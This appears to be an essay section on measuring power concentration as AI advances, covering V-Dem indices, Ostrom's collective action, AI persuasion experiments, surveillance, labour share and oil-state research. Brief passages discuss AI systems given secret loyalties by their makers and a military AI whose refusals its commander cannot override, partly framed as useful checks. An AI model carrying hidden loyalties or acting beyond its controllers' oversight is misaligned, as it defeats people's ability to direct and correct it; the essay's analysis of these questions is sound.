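The table applies all four criteria to the same cases. A warning means that the criterion gives a reason to consider the situation dangerous.

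| Case | Balance | How few decide | Contestability and reversibility | Freedom from domination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong society, barely functioning state | Unbalanced, but in society's favour | No warning | No warning about the state | Warning about local strongmen |
| Divided elites, passive public | Warning about the public; none if rival elites count | Warning | No warning while elites stay divided | Warning |
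| Generous ruler nobody can remove | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| AI company richer than its regulator, in a working democracy | No warning while others can still stop it | Warning about decisions on AI only | No warning if the law keeps up | Warning about users without redress |
| Country balanced at home that dominates others | No warning at home; warning abroad | No warning at home; warning abroad | No warning at home; warning abroad | Warning |

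A literal test of balance gives a false alarm when society is strong and the state barely functions. The contest model treats a weak state as one of its stable outcomes, but nobody in such a country holds concentrated national power. Testing only for a minimum level of societal strength avoids this mistake. People may still suffer, since no state protects them from a violent neighbour or clan leader. Weimar Germany had a far stronger state, but its fall is a reason for caution about any strong society with weak political institutions.

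**Divided elites and a passive public.** Suppose two AI companies and a government keep each other in check while most people pay no attention. Each elite faces opponents who could stop it, so none can easily take over alone. But the public's safety depends on a rivalry it doesn't control, and an alliance between any two of the three might end that rivalry. The small number of decision-makers would be a sign of this danger even while the rivalry lasted.

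A generous ruler meets all four criteria for dangerous concentration, even though his subjects may be better off than people in most democracies. He would not meet a criterion based on welfare. The full definition in Stead and Hobbs might not cover him either, because it also requires severe disempowerment of the majority. The answer depends on whether losing all say in government counts as severe when daily life is comfortable.

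A rich AI company may be able to hire better lawyers than its regulator, but its wealth doesn't let it ignore a court order that police and banks will enforce. It would be more dangerous if the government could not function without the company's systems. Hamilton adds that AI companies may be hard to restrain because they operate across borders and innovate faster than states can regulate them. The time limit on stopping power matters here because a court victory after five years may come too late.

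The domination criterion gives a warning earlier than the others, perhaps too early. One of Hamilton's examples is a man shopping for an engagement ring who has to use a private browser so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour because of a power he can't control, but few people would call this dangerous concentration. To give useful warnings, the criterion needs a way to rank cases of domination by how much they affect and how hard they are to escape.

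Whether the government of a country that dominates others is in balance with society depends on who counts as society. It is in balance if only citizens count, but it may be far too strong if everyone outside its elite counts, including foreigners. Hamilton notes that republican theorists have emphasised protecting states from international domination, so they have no reason to exclude foreigners.

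Citizens of the dominant country should worry too. Hadshar's account of how past tyrannies ended implies that a country without rivals has lost an important check on its own future rulers. Its internal balance would have to hold without outside help, possibly for a very long time.

### When companies and governments are rivals

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War set a company against part of a government. In a conflict like that, the public may want either side to be strong enough to stop the other, so there is no single balance between elites and society to measure.

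Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government has a strength of 5, an AI company 3 and the rest of the public 2, and that allies can add their strengths. There are three comparisons to make:

- If the government tries to seize power, it faces the company and the public, 5 against 5.
- If the company tries, it faces the government and the public, 3 against 7.
- If the government and the company join forces, the public faces them alone, 2 against 8.

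The first two comparisons look fairly safe, but the third is disastrous. Real strengths may not simply add together, but the example shows why the likelihood of an alliance matters as much as each side's resources. Frederick William's deal with the Prussian nobles was dangerous because it created such an alliance.

A policy can improve one comparison while making another worse. In the Qureshi interview, Hadshar discusses audits that check whether a company has given its AI systems secret loyalties. These audits could help prevent a coup by the company, but they would also prevent a well-intentioned company from using a secret loyalty to shut down systems that a government was misusing to seize power. The audits may still be a good idea, but anyone assessing them should look at all three comparisons.

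Tech Policy Press' *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* instead draws the line between labour and capital. This is practical because economists already measure workers' share of national income. The LessWrong map argues that it doesn't matter for this purpose whether AI companies, chip makers or other businesses capture the gains, since all are capital. But the division leaves out much of what matters in a coup, since a general, for example, may own very little. A worker with a pension fund also belongs partly to both sides. The division is more useful for studying elite dependence than for deciding who could stop a president.

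### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* proposes counting some AI systems as societal actors, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Under its test, an entity is an actor, whether or not it is conscious, if others have to adapt to its operations, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass or override it. By this test, an automated system that freezes bank accounts may qualify, but a market doesn't, because it emerges from what many separate actors do and makes no decisions of its own.

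The proposal includes a table of how each actor can check the others. The table is helpful as a list of ways to resist an AI system. For example, people can refuse to use it, the state can ban it, and enterprises can limit its capabilities. The examples of AI checking the other actors include displacing workers, manipulating choices and moving too fast for regulators. These are effects of using AI, and they don't show that an AI system has an interest of its own and can make a company or government give way.

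*The Digital Gorilla* itself describes AI's legitimacy as "entirely derivative", coming from the people and institutions that design, use and rely on it. One of its examples is the algorithm the UK government used to grade students after cancelling their exams in 2020. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and a public outcry forced the government to abandon it. The contest was between the public and the government, and the algorithm had no power of its own once the government gave in.

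When measuring balance, then, it usually makes sense to count an AI system as part of the strength of whoever can direct it or switch it off. Counting it separately could make a company look weaker than it is, because its most important asset would appear under another heading. It could also hide who is responsible for what the system does. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. Sparks and Jayaram add that a bank's lending algorithm may still transmit the will of the people who made it, so customers need a way to challenge its decisions.

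The exception is an AI system that its controller can't reliably direct. The LessWrong map suggests building AI systems with different allegiances so that they check each other. If a military AI refused an unlawful order and its commander couldn't override the refusal, it would act as a reluctant soldier does today. An estimate of who could stop a coup should count that AI against the commander, even though he owns it.

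## Measuring how well society can organise

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how groups overcome the collective action problems that limit society's capacity to organise. Many of her cases were fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users ran themselves, sometimes for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter, and the official who caught an offender kept half the fine.

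Five conditions for collective action stand out in her work:

- **Communication.** People have to talk before they can agree on a plan. In laboratory games that Ostrom ran with Roy Gardner and James Walker, groups that could talk earned far more from a shared resource than groups that couldn't.
- **Trust.** Each person must expect enough of the others to keep their word.
- **Monitoring.** Members can see who is doing their part.
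- **Sanctions.** People who don't do their part pay a price, usually a small one at first.
- **Conflict resolution.** The group can settle quarrels cheaply before they split it.

A strike needs all five. Workers have to meet, believe their colleagues will stay out, see who crosses the picket line, make crossing it unpleasant, and agree on when to go back.

Unlike Törbel's farmers, people organising against an elite have an opponent who wants them to fail and who can plant informers, buy off leaders or cut the phone lines. Another of Ostrom's conditions is that outside authorities must leave the group free to make its own rules, and this matters more here than it did in the Alps.

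### V-Dem's civil society index

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes a core civil society index for most of the world. V-Dem defines a robust civil society as one that is independent of the state and in which citizens freely pursue their goals, "however conceived" (reproduced in Food Systems Dashboard's *Civil society participation index*). That definition would cover a farmers' league whether it helped the Nazis or fought them.

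The index combines expert ratings of how tightly the government controls which organisations may form and operate, how severely it represses them, and how actively people take part in them by choice. Because the first two ratings describe what the government does, the index comes closer to measuring Ostrom's additional condition, freedom from outside interference, than to measuring the five conditions that make a group effective.

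Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, explain how V-Dem produces its ratings. It recruits about five specialists for each country and subject, most of them academics, and aims for at least three of the five to be nationals or permanent residents. Each picks a category on a short scale and states how confident they are. The difficulty is that one expert's "moderate" repression may be another's "severe". V-Dem deals with this by treating each rating as an imperfect reading of an underlying level. In simplified form:

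P(rating above category k) = Φ[β(z − τₖ)]

Here z is the country's true level, τₖ is this expert's cut-off for moving up from category k, β is the expert's reliability, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose z is 0.5 and two equally reliable experts (β = 1) have cut-offs of 0 and 1. The lenient expert gives the same country the higher rating 69% of the time, and the strict one 31%. The model estimates cut-offs and reliabilities from patterns of agreement, which only works if experts rate some of the same cases. About 600 experts have rated more than one country, and many also rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, called anchoring vignettes.

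This corrects for differences in standards. It can't correct for something that none of the experts can see.

V-Dem then merges the three ratings by factor analysis, which works roughly like a weighted average, so a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. Coppedge and colleagues, discussing their democracy indices, say that multiplying makes more sense if every attribute is necessary. The choice would matter a lot for an index of Ostrom's five conditions. Suppose each condition scores 0.8 and surveillance then cuts communication to 0.1. The average falls from 0.80 to 0.66, but the product falls from 0.33 to 0.04. Ostrom's games give some support to multiplying, since groups that could fine each other but couldn't talk did badly once the cost of the fines was deducted from their earnings.

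*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that between 2015 and 2025, repression of civil society organisations worsened in 39 countries, and governments tightened control over how these organisations form and operate in 37. The report counts only declines that are both sizeable and larger than the margin of error. Freedom of association fell in 24 countries and rose in five, whereas in the 1990s it rose in 54 and fell in two.

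V-Dem's nearest measure of communication is a separate rating called "engaged society". The top score goes to countries where large numbers of ordinary people discuss major policies among themselves, in the media, in associations or in the streets (Our World in Data, *Engaged society*, 2024). Nord and colleagues report that this rating fell in 34 countries over the same decade.

Other trackers agree with V-Dem, but not independently of it. Scroll.in reports that CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, found that 83 countries and territories routinely denied civic freedoms in 2025, up from 67 in 2020. Its country ratings, produced by the CIVICUS Monitor, use V-Dem's rating of peaceful assembly as one input.

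Permission to organise also differs from the ability to do it. CIVICUS describes movements, some led by young people, that protested in the streets despite systematic repression. An organisation can be legal but have no money, and CIVICUS reports a worsening funding crisis as government donors cut back and more states restrict foreign grants.

V-Dem also doesn't measure democracy inside corporations, as Coppedge and colleagues say in a footnote, and its civil society ratings cover what people can do in relation to the state. A country could have an excellent score even if the staff and customers of its largest AI company had no way to act together against the company.

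### Unions, protests and memberships

Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, has the advantage of counting people who have already joined an organisation, but it only loosely indicates what they can do together. About one employee in ten is a union member in both France and the United States, yet collective agreements cover nearly all French employees and only a small minority of American ones. In Sweden and Denmark, unions help to run unemployment insurance, which gives people a reason to join even if they would never strike. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions has hundreds of millions of members but answers to the Communist Party, so its membership does not measure workers' ability to oppose the party's leaders.

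Automation could shrink unions without changing union density, the share of employees who are union members. If a country has ten million employees and two million union members, its density is 20%. If machines take half of all jobs, union and non-union alike, density is still 20%, but the unions have lost a million members. Studies that use density to track the effects of AI should therefore also report union members as a share of all adults.

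Protest data, such as the counts that Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED) builds from news reports and local sources, record what people have done. If power is a potential, as Lukes held, a low count is weak evidence that people can't organise. East Germany saw little open protest before the autumn of 1989, when the crowds in Leipzig grew from thousands to hundreds of thousands within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran explained such surprises by arguing that people hide their opposition until they see enough others show theirs. Censorship also makes low counts hard to interpret, because a crackdown that silences reporters as well as protesters may look like calm.

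Surveys such as the World Values Survey ask people which associations they belong to and whether most people can be trusted. The second question gives some of the most direct evidence of trust available for many countries, though it measures trust in strangers rather than, for example, trust that a workmate will stay out on strike. Membership figures can also hide how much members do. The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that American civic life moved from federations with local branches to professionally run groups whose members mainly send money. A survey may count a donor and a branch secretary equally, even though only the secretary has practice in running meetings and getting people to turn up.

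No widely used national indicator seems to measure monitoring, sanctions or conflict resolution inside groups. This is a large gap, because these practices help determine whether a movement survives its first defeat or bribe.

### Language models as raters

In the July 2026 preprint *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Ebrahim Songhori tried to put state and society on a common scale. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B) scored both from 0 to 10 in twelve countries, decade by decade up to 2020. The bottom of the society scale means that collective action is nearly impossible, and the top means that society "pervasively shapes and checks" what the state does.

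For each decade, a model first lists the events and trends that strengthened or weakened the state or society. It then uses that list, the scoring guide and its earlier scores to produce new scores. For Britain in 1829–1838, Claude's list included Catholic emancipation, London's new police force and the Great Reform Act. Claude raised society's score from 6.5 to 7.5 and the state's from 7.5 to 8. The whole exercise took about 1,600 model calls and cost roughly $15.

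Most of the resulting paths look sensible. Chile leaves Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor with the 1973 coup and moves back towards it after 1990, while Iran and China end up with dominant states. Songhori had expected Zambia to have a state that existed mainly on paper, but the models put it in the corridor.

He then compared Claude's scores with V-Dem's, using the core civil society index for society and a rating of the state's authority over its territory for the state. The table gives rank correlations for eight of the countries, where 1 means two series rise and fall together and 0 means no relationship. The last column shows how well the four models agreed about changes in society's power, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

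| Country | Society, levels | Society, changes | State, changes | Agreement between models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| France | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Chile | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Somalia | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Iran | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| United States | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
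| Lebanon | −0.20 | 0.24 | −0.33 | 0.34 |

Correlating changes is a harder test than correlating levels, because two series that both rise over two centuries will correlate well in levels even if none of their turning points match. The negative figure for the United States means little, because V-Dem rates American civil society as high and nearly flat throughout, leaving almost no variation to correlate with.

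Songhori describes the agreement on changes in state power as near zero for most countries. That description fits France, Britain, Iran and the United States, but the figures for all twelve countries range from −0.33 to 0.79. The highest, for Somalia, is based on only six periods, too few to rule out chance. He attributes the weak results to V-Dem's measure, which is close to its maximum for any established state and so can't reflect the growth of a tax office or a welfare system. If he is right, this comparison is weak evidence for or against the models' state scores.

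The preprint gives two figures for the models' overall agreement on society, 0.70 in the text and 0.66 in the table. Only the figure in the text reaches 0.67, which researchers conventionally treat as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. The figure for the state is 0.68, so the claim that the models agree more about society than about the state also holds only for the figure in the text.

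Even much closer agreement with V-Dem would be weak evidence of accuracy. V-Dem's scores are public and almost certainly in the models' training data, so a model may be reproducing expert ratings instead of producing an independent one. Four models trained on much the same texts can also share a mistake. Songhori acknowledges this. His printed example also suggests that the theory influences the scores, since Claude's list of events for Britain ends with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the period as one of balanced growth within the corridor. Translating the prompts into five other languages changed the scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average, but the models often kept reasoning in English.

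The atlas is best treated as an inexpensive first draft that historians can use to decide where to look. It is a single-author preprint, no human experts did the same scoring task, and it doesn't score companies or AI.

### Surveillance and persuasion

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch a population of 16 million. AI could do much of the listening, transcribing and sorting with far fewer people. This surveillance threatens communication first and then trust, because organisers will find it hard to plan anything if they can't tell who is reading their messages or whether a new recruit is a real person.

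The best evidence on how surveillance affects unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, matched government purchases of facial-recognition AI with data on local unrest. Unrest led local authorities to buy more of the technology, and places that had bought more then had less unrest in conditions that would normally have produced it. The study covers only one country and technology that predates current language models, but it is more informative than a list of countries that own cameras because it links surveillance to what people later did.

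V-Dem's data include a companion survey on the politics of the internet and social media, documented in *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026). Experts rate, among other things, how thoroughly governments monitor political content on social media and how often ordinary people use social media to organise offline. These ratings belong in any index of society's capacity to organise, although experts can rate only the monitoring they know about.

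If an elite can persuade people not to meet, it doesn't have to stop them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

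| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

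The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater sent 54 in about 95 seconds. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

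In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with control conversations, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither showed an effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to keep anybody out of a union for long. A company whose assistant people consult every day could repeat the message, but nobody has yet shown whether repetition makes the effect last.

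None of the experiments measured whether people would join a group or take a risk for it. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders people already know and trust. If so, a local branch whose members are friends would be harder to divide by persuasion than a mailing list of the same size, which is another reason not to count all members equally.

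Who gains from cheap persuasion depends on who controls it. A small charity or a tenants' group could now afford advocacy that only rich campaigns could buy before. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access, the companies that supply the models could still bias the outcome by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for.

### Cheaper organising and scrutiny

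AI can also help with each of Ostrom's five conditions. Translation lets warehouse workers who share no language plan together, and drafting tools help a group with no lawyer write a passable first letter to its employer. A promising example of monitoring dates from 2016, well before current models, when Brazilian volunteers started Operação Serenata de Amor. Its software checked the expense claims of members of Congress and publicly flagged suspicious ones. This kind of scrutiny works only if the government keeps publishing the records.

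Conflict resolution has the best experimental evidence. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published tests of an AI mediator with thousands of UK participants. People in small groups wrote down their views on a divisive question. The AI drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more than half the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

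Agreeing on a statement is much less risky, though, than agreeing to be the first to walk out, which may mean losing a job. The mediator's owner could also favour some compromises without the group noticing.

It is unclear whether elites or society gain more overall. Both have access to the same tools, but an elite may be able to surveil and persuade people with a small staff and without anyone's consent. A movement still has to get thousands of people to trust each other, and automation helps less with that. I expect the elite to have the advantage where it controls the networks people organise on, and a much smaller advantage where it doesn't.

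### Whether an index would show the loss in time

A government could install a system that reads every private message and identifies likely organisers, but arrest nobody. Associations would stay legal, and attendance, union density and the low number of protests would not change. Every indicator in this section except the rating of online monitoring could stay the same. Society's reduced ability to organise would become visible only in a crisis, when the government detained a few hundred people on the first night and nobody else knew whom to call.

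Expert ratings can fall quickly when damage to democracy is public. The V-Dem Institute reports that the United States' score on its liberal democracy index fell by 24% in a single year, taking the country from 20th to 51st place. The institute attributes the fall to open acts such as undercutting checks and balances and politicising the civil service.

V-Dem looks for small annual declines on its electoral democracy index, and confirms that a country is becoming more autocratic only when these add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A country that lost 0.02 a year would therefore take at least five years to qualify. Nord and colleagues explain that V-Dem then back-dates the episode to when the decline began, and that it is deliberately cautious to prevent false alarms. This is good practice for historians, but a warning that arrives five years late may be useless against an elite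 whose AI improves every few months.

Language-model scores have a similar bias towards visible events. In Songhori's atlas, the largest single change in every country's scores comes with an institutional rupture. Iranian society scores highest in the 1970s and drops only in the 1980s, once the new revolutionary state is firmly in charge. The instructions cover slow trends as well as events, so a model could in principle pick up a gradual loss if somebody had written about it.

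One improvement would be to use V-Dem's vignettes for situations that have not happened yet. Experts could rate an imaginary country where associations are free but an automated system reads all their messages, and then rate the same country without the system. Similar ratings would be good evidence that the scale misses how such surveillance weakens society's ability to organise.

Small tests of real organisations would be more direct. The American union organiser Jane McAlevey recommended "structure tests" before a strike, such as asking every worker to sign a public petition or wear a badge on the same day, to find out how many would take a minor risk and in which departments support was weak. A federation of unions, churches or neighbourhood groups could run a similar test every year and record how many people took part and how long it took to reach them. Falling participation with steady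 membership would be an early sign that the federation was losing strength. The results would need careful protection, because the names of participants would be just as useful to the elite as to the organisers.

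## Measuring how far elites depend on other people

In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to come back and then fired more than 11,000 of them. Their union was disciplined and few people outside it could do the job, but the government could manage without the strikers because supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept most flights running.

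An elite's dependence on other people is partly how much it loses when they stop cooperating and partly how long it can bear the loss. Britain still got most of its electricity from coal at the time of the 1984–85 miners' strike, but the government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations beforehand. The miners stayed out for a year without causing power cuts, and the government could hold out longer than they could go without pay.

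Different elites also depend on different people and resources. The head of an AI company needs engineers, electricity and customers, but not soldiers. A head of state needs officials, tax revenue and soldiers, who could desert. The labour share is relevant to both, while the other indicators below mainly concern whoever controls the state.

### Four forms of dependence

The usual indicator of how far elites depend on other people's work is the labour share, the percentage of the value of production that workers receive as pay. A high share suggests that production needs a lot of human work, but it doesn't show whether employers can replace one group of workers with another. Foreigners make up nearly 90% of the population of the United Arab Emirates and do most of the private-sector work. The economy would stop without them, yet the government can deport anyone who organises a strike and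 let in a replacement.

**Revenue.** The indicator is the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about 11% from corporate income tax. The 84% figure somewhat overstates its reliance on wages, because individuals also pay income tax on capital gains and business profits. The top 1% of taxpayers also pay about 40% of federal income tax, so a government could depend heavily on personal taxes without needing most people's contribution. On the other hand, the indicator leaves out sales taxes, which people pay out of their wages.

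**Force.** *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tracks soldiers as a share of the population in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because soldiers had to live off the land they marched through. Countries with more railway lines mobilised a larger share of their people, and armies of 10% of the population became possible. Countries that later acquired cruise missiles mobilised a smaller share.

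This ratio counts the soldiers a state has, which may be many more than it needs. For tracking the effect of AI, it would be better to know how many people it takes to carry out a particular operation, such as patrolling a city. Even "unmanned" weapons can need many people. Around 2011, the US Air Force used about 170 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours.

**Administration.** The relevant number is how many officials must cooperate before a decision takes effect. Total staff numbers are a poor substitute. For example, the US federal government lost roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce in 2025, mostly through resignations and dismissals that had little to do with AI doing the work. It would be more informative to trace one decision, such as an order to detain someone, and count the people who could each block it.

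Suppose ten officials have to act on the order and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the order goes through 35% of the time. If software takes over seven of the ten jobs, that rises to 73%. Real officials watch each other, so one official's refusal or obedience may lead others to do the same. Still, the calculation shows why a ruler might care more about automating a few key posts than about shrinking the civil service.

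### How a small labour share can hide great leverage

A fall in the labour share looks like a fall in workers' power, but this depends on how easily machines can replace the people who stop work. Economists often describe production with a formula like this:

Y = [(1 − b)K^ρ + bL^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital (including AI and robots), and L is labour. The weight b sets how much labour counts in production, and ρ sets how easily capital can replace it. If ρ is 1, machines can replace missing workers at a fixed rate, without limit. If ρ is −1, machines are poor replacements for workers, and many of them are of little use without people to work with them.

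Let K and L both start at 1, so output is also 1. If workers and owners of capital each earn what their last unit adds to output, the labour share equals b. The table shows how much output falls when people withdraw some or all of their labour. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Labour withdrawn | Share 60%, ρ = −1 | Share 10%, ρ = −1 | Share 60%, ρ = 1 | Share 10%, ρ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
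| Half | 37.5% | 9% | 30% | 5% |
| Nine-tenths | 84% | 47% | 54% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 60% | 10% |

The labour share is a fairly good guide to how much production falls when half the workforce walks out, whatever the value of ρ. But it can be badly wrong when everyone walks out, because workers who earn only a tenth of income can still bring production to a halt if machines can't run without them.

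But they have to organise almost everyone to use this hidden leverage. With a labour share of 10% and ρ at −1, a strike by half the workforce cuts output by 9%, and a strike by nine-tenths cuts it by 47%. The capacity to organise therefore matters more as the labour share shrinks, as long as people remain a bottleneck.

The elite's loss from a strike can also differ from the fall in output. If the elite owns the capital and ρ is 1, a strike doesn't reduce its income, because the lost output equals the wages the strikers give up. If ρ is −1, a strike by half the workforce cuts the owners' income by 61% when the labour share is 60%, and by 17% when it is 10%. These figures assume that pay adjusts immediately, which it rarely does in a real dispute, but they suggest that ρ matters at least as much as the labour share.

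Most estimates from past data put ρ below zero, but those data come from machines that needed operators. An AI system that can do a whole job might raise ρ long before the labour share falls much. Real work stoppages would give more direct evidence. Researchers could record how much output a firm lost in a strike and how quickly its managers worked around it, then check whether similar strikes become less disruptive as firms adopt AI.

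### The winning coalition

Another way to measure dependence is to count the supporters a ruler has to keep. This measure comes from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition may include close to half the voters in a democracy, and perhaps a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

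The size of a ruler's coalition affects how he spends money. If he has $1 billion and needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs ten million supporters, he can give them only $100 each, and they would probably prefer him to spend the money on hospitals and courts that everybody can use. On this theory, a large coalition makes even a selfish ruler provide public goods.

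The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate matters too, because a supporter who deserts to a rival can't be sure of a place in the rival's coalition. If a ruler needs 1,000 people and can draw them from a million, each supporter is easy to replace and has only about one chance in a thousand of being needed if a rival takes over. Supporters in that position tend to stay loyal even if the ruler treats them badly.

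Suppose AI cuts the number of necessary supporters from 1,000 to 100. The ruler can still pay each of them $1 million and keep the other $900 million. The remaining supporters have even more reason to be loyal, because their chance of being among a rival's necessary supporters has fallen to one in ten thousand. This prediction assumes that supporters are interchangeable. If the hundred include the only engineers who can retrain the army's AI, they may have more leverage than the thousand did. A small group can also conspire more easily than a large one.

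The winning coalition works better as a concept than as a measure. The book's index scores four features of a regime instead of counting supporters: whether the military rules, how openly and how competitively the country chooses its chief executive, and how freely parties compete. A president who replaced his soldiers with loyal machines would keep the same score until he changed the elections too. In 2008, the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone showed that many of the theory's results disappeared once they properly controlled for democracy. The concept is still useful for studying AI, but researchers would need to apply it by listing the posts whose holders could block a ruler's orders.

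### Oil revenue and democracy

Oil provides the closest historical test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's money. A ruler with oil income can keep taxes low, hand out jobs and contracts, and pay the army well. The political scientist Michael Ross has argued for over two decades that this helps dictators survive, and his review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

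Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies mostly compared different countries over a few decades, but countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. A country might also rely on oil because bad government has held back the rest of its economy. To deal with these problems, Haber and Menaldo built a dataset covering 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with itself over time. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

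In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and models but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They also found no strong sign of a resource curse before then, but afterwards oil strongly reduced the chance that an authoritarian country would become democratic. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries below that threshold became democratic more than twice as often as those above it, or five times as often if the threshold is $500.

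According to Andersen and Ross, the reason is that governments did not get most of the oil money until the 1970s. Before that, a few international companies controlled production and shipping and kept most of the profits. Almost all the oil exporters in the developing world then nationalised their industries. The long dataset contains little information about earlier periods anyway, since no country earned $100 of oil income per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949.

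They also found a mistake in one of Haber and Menaldo's arguments. Haber and Menaldo had classed 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources as helped or unaffected by those resources, largely because most of these countries became more democratic over time. But countries without oil democratised even faster. Lall later reanalysed the data with a better method for handling missing values and also found a resource curse only after the nationalisations.

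*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracked 36 countries from ten years before their oil production per person peaked to twenty years after. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. Much of the world also became more democratic over the same period, which makes that count less impressive. Relative to the general trend in the sample, democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points 15 years after the peak, and by about 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980.

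The timing also fits the theory. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and over the next few years there were more protests for democracy and more competitive elections. Repression did not fall until about ten years after the peak, so a drop in repression doesn't explain the early protests. Still, Andersen and colleagues are cautious about claiming that the decline in oil caused the change.

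The evidence for a resource curse since about 1980 is now fairly strong. Its main weakness is that many of the largest producers are in the Middle East, which largely missed the wave of democratisation that followed. It carries over to AI only in part:

- **Who gets the money.** AI profits now go mostly to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. If the parallel holds, the danger from the government would grow once it took a large share of those profits through taxes or ownership. Until then, the company's leaders would be the elite to worry about.
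- **Where the country starts.** Oil made dictatorships less likely to become democratic. This doesn't mean that AI revenue would turn democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and it remained one.
- **What else the ruler needs.** Even the richest oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. AI might replace many of them as well as their taxes, so its effect could be stronger than oil's.

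Rulers may still look after people whose taxes they don't need. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea 109 of every 1,000 infants were still dying. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to the threat of revolt. If they are right, an organised population can win concessions from a government that doesn't need its taxes, as long as it can still threaten to revolt.

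### Conscription and the vote

Many historians have linked mass armies to mass voting. Governments that conscripted men may have had to give them the vote in return, or may have feared what armed and trained men would do if refused it.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested both ideas with data on conscription and voting rights since the Napoleonic Wars. They excluded years when all men in a country could already vote, which left 1,371 country-years (one country observed for one year). Governments extended the vote to more social classes of men 47 times in those years. Conscription made such an extension more likely, but only while the country was at war.

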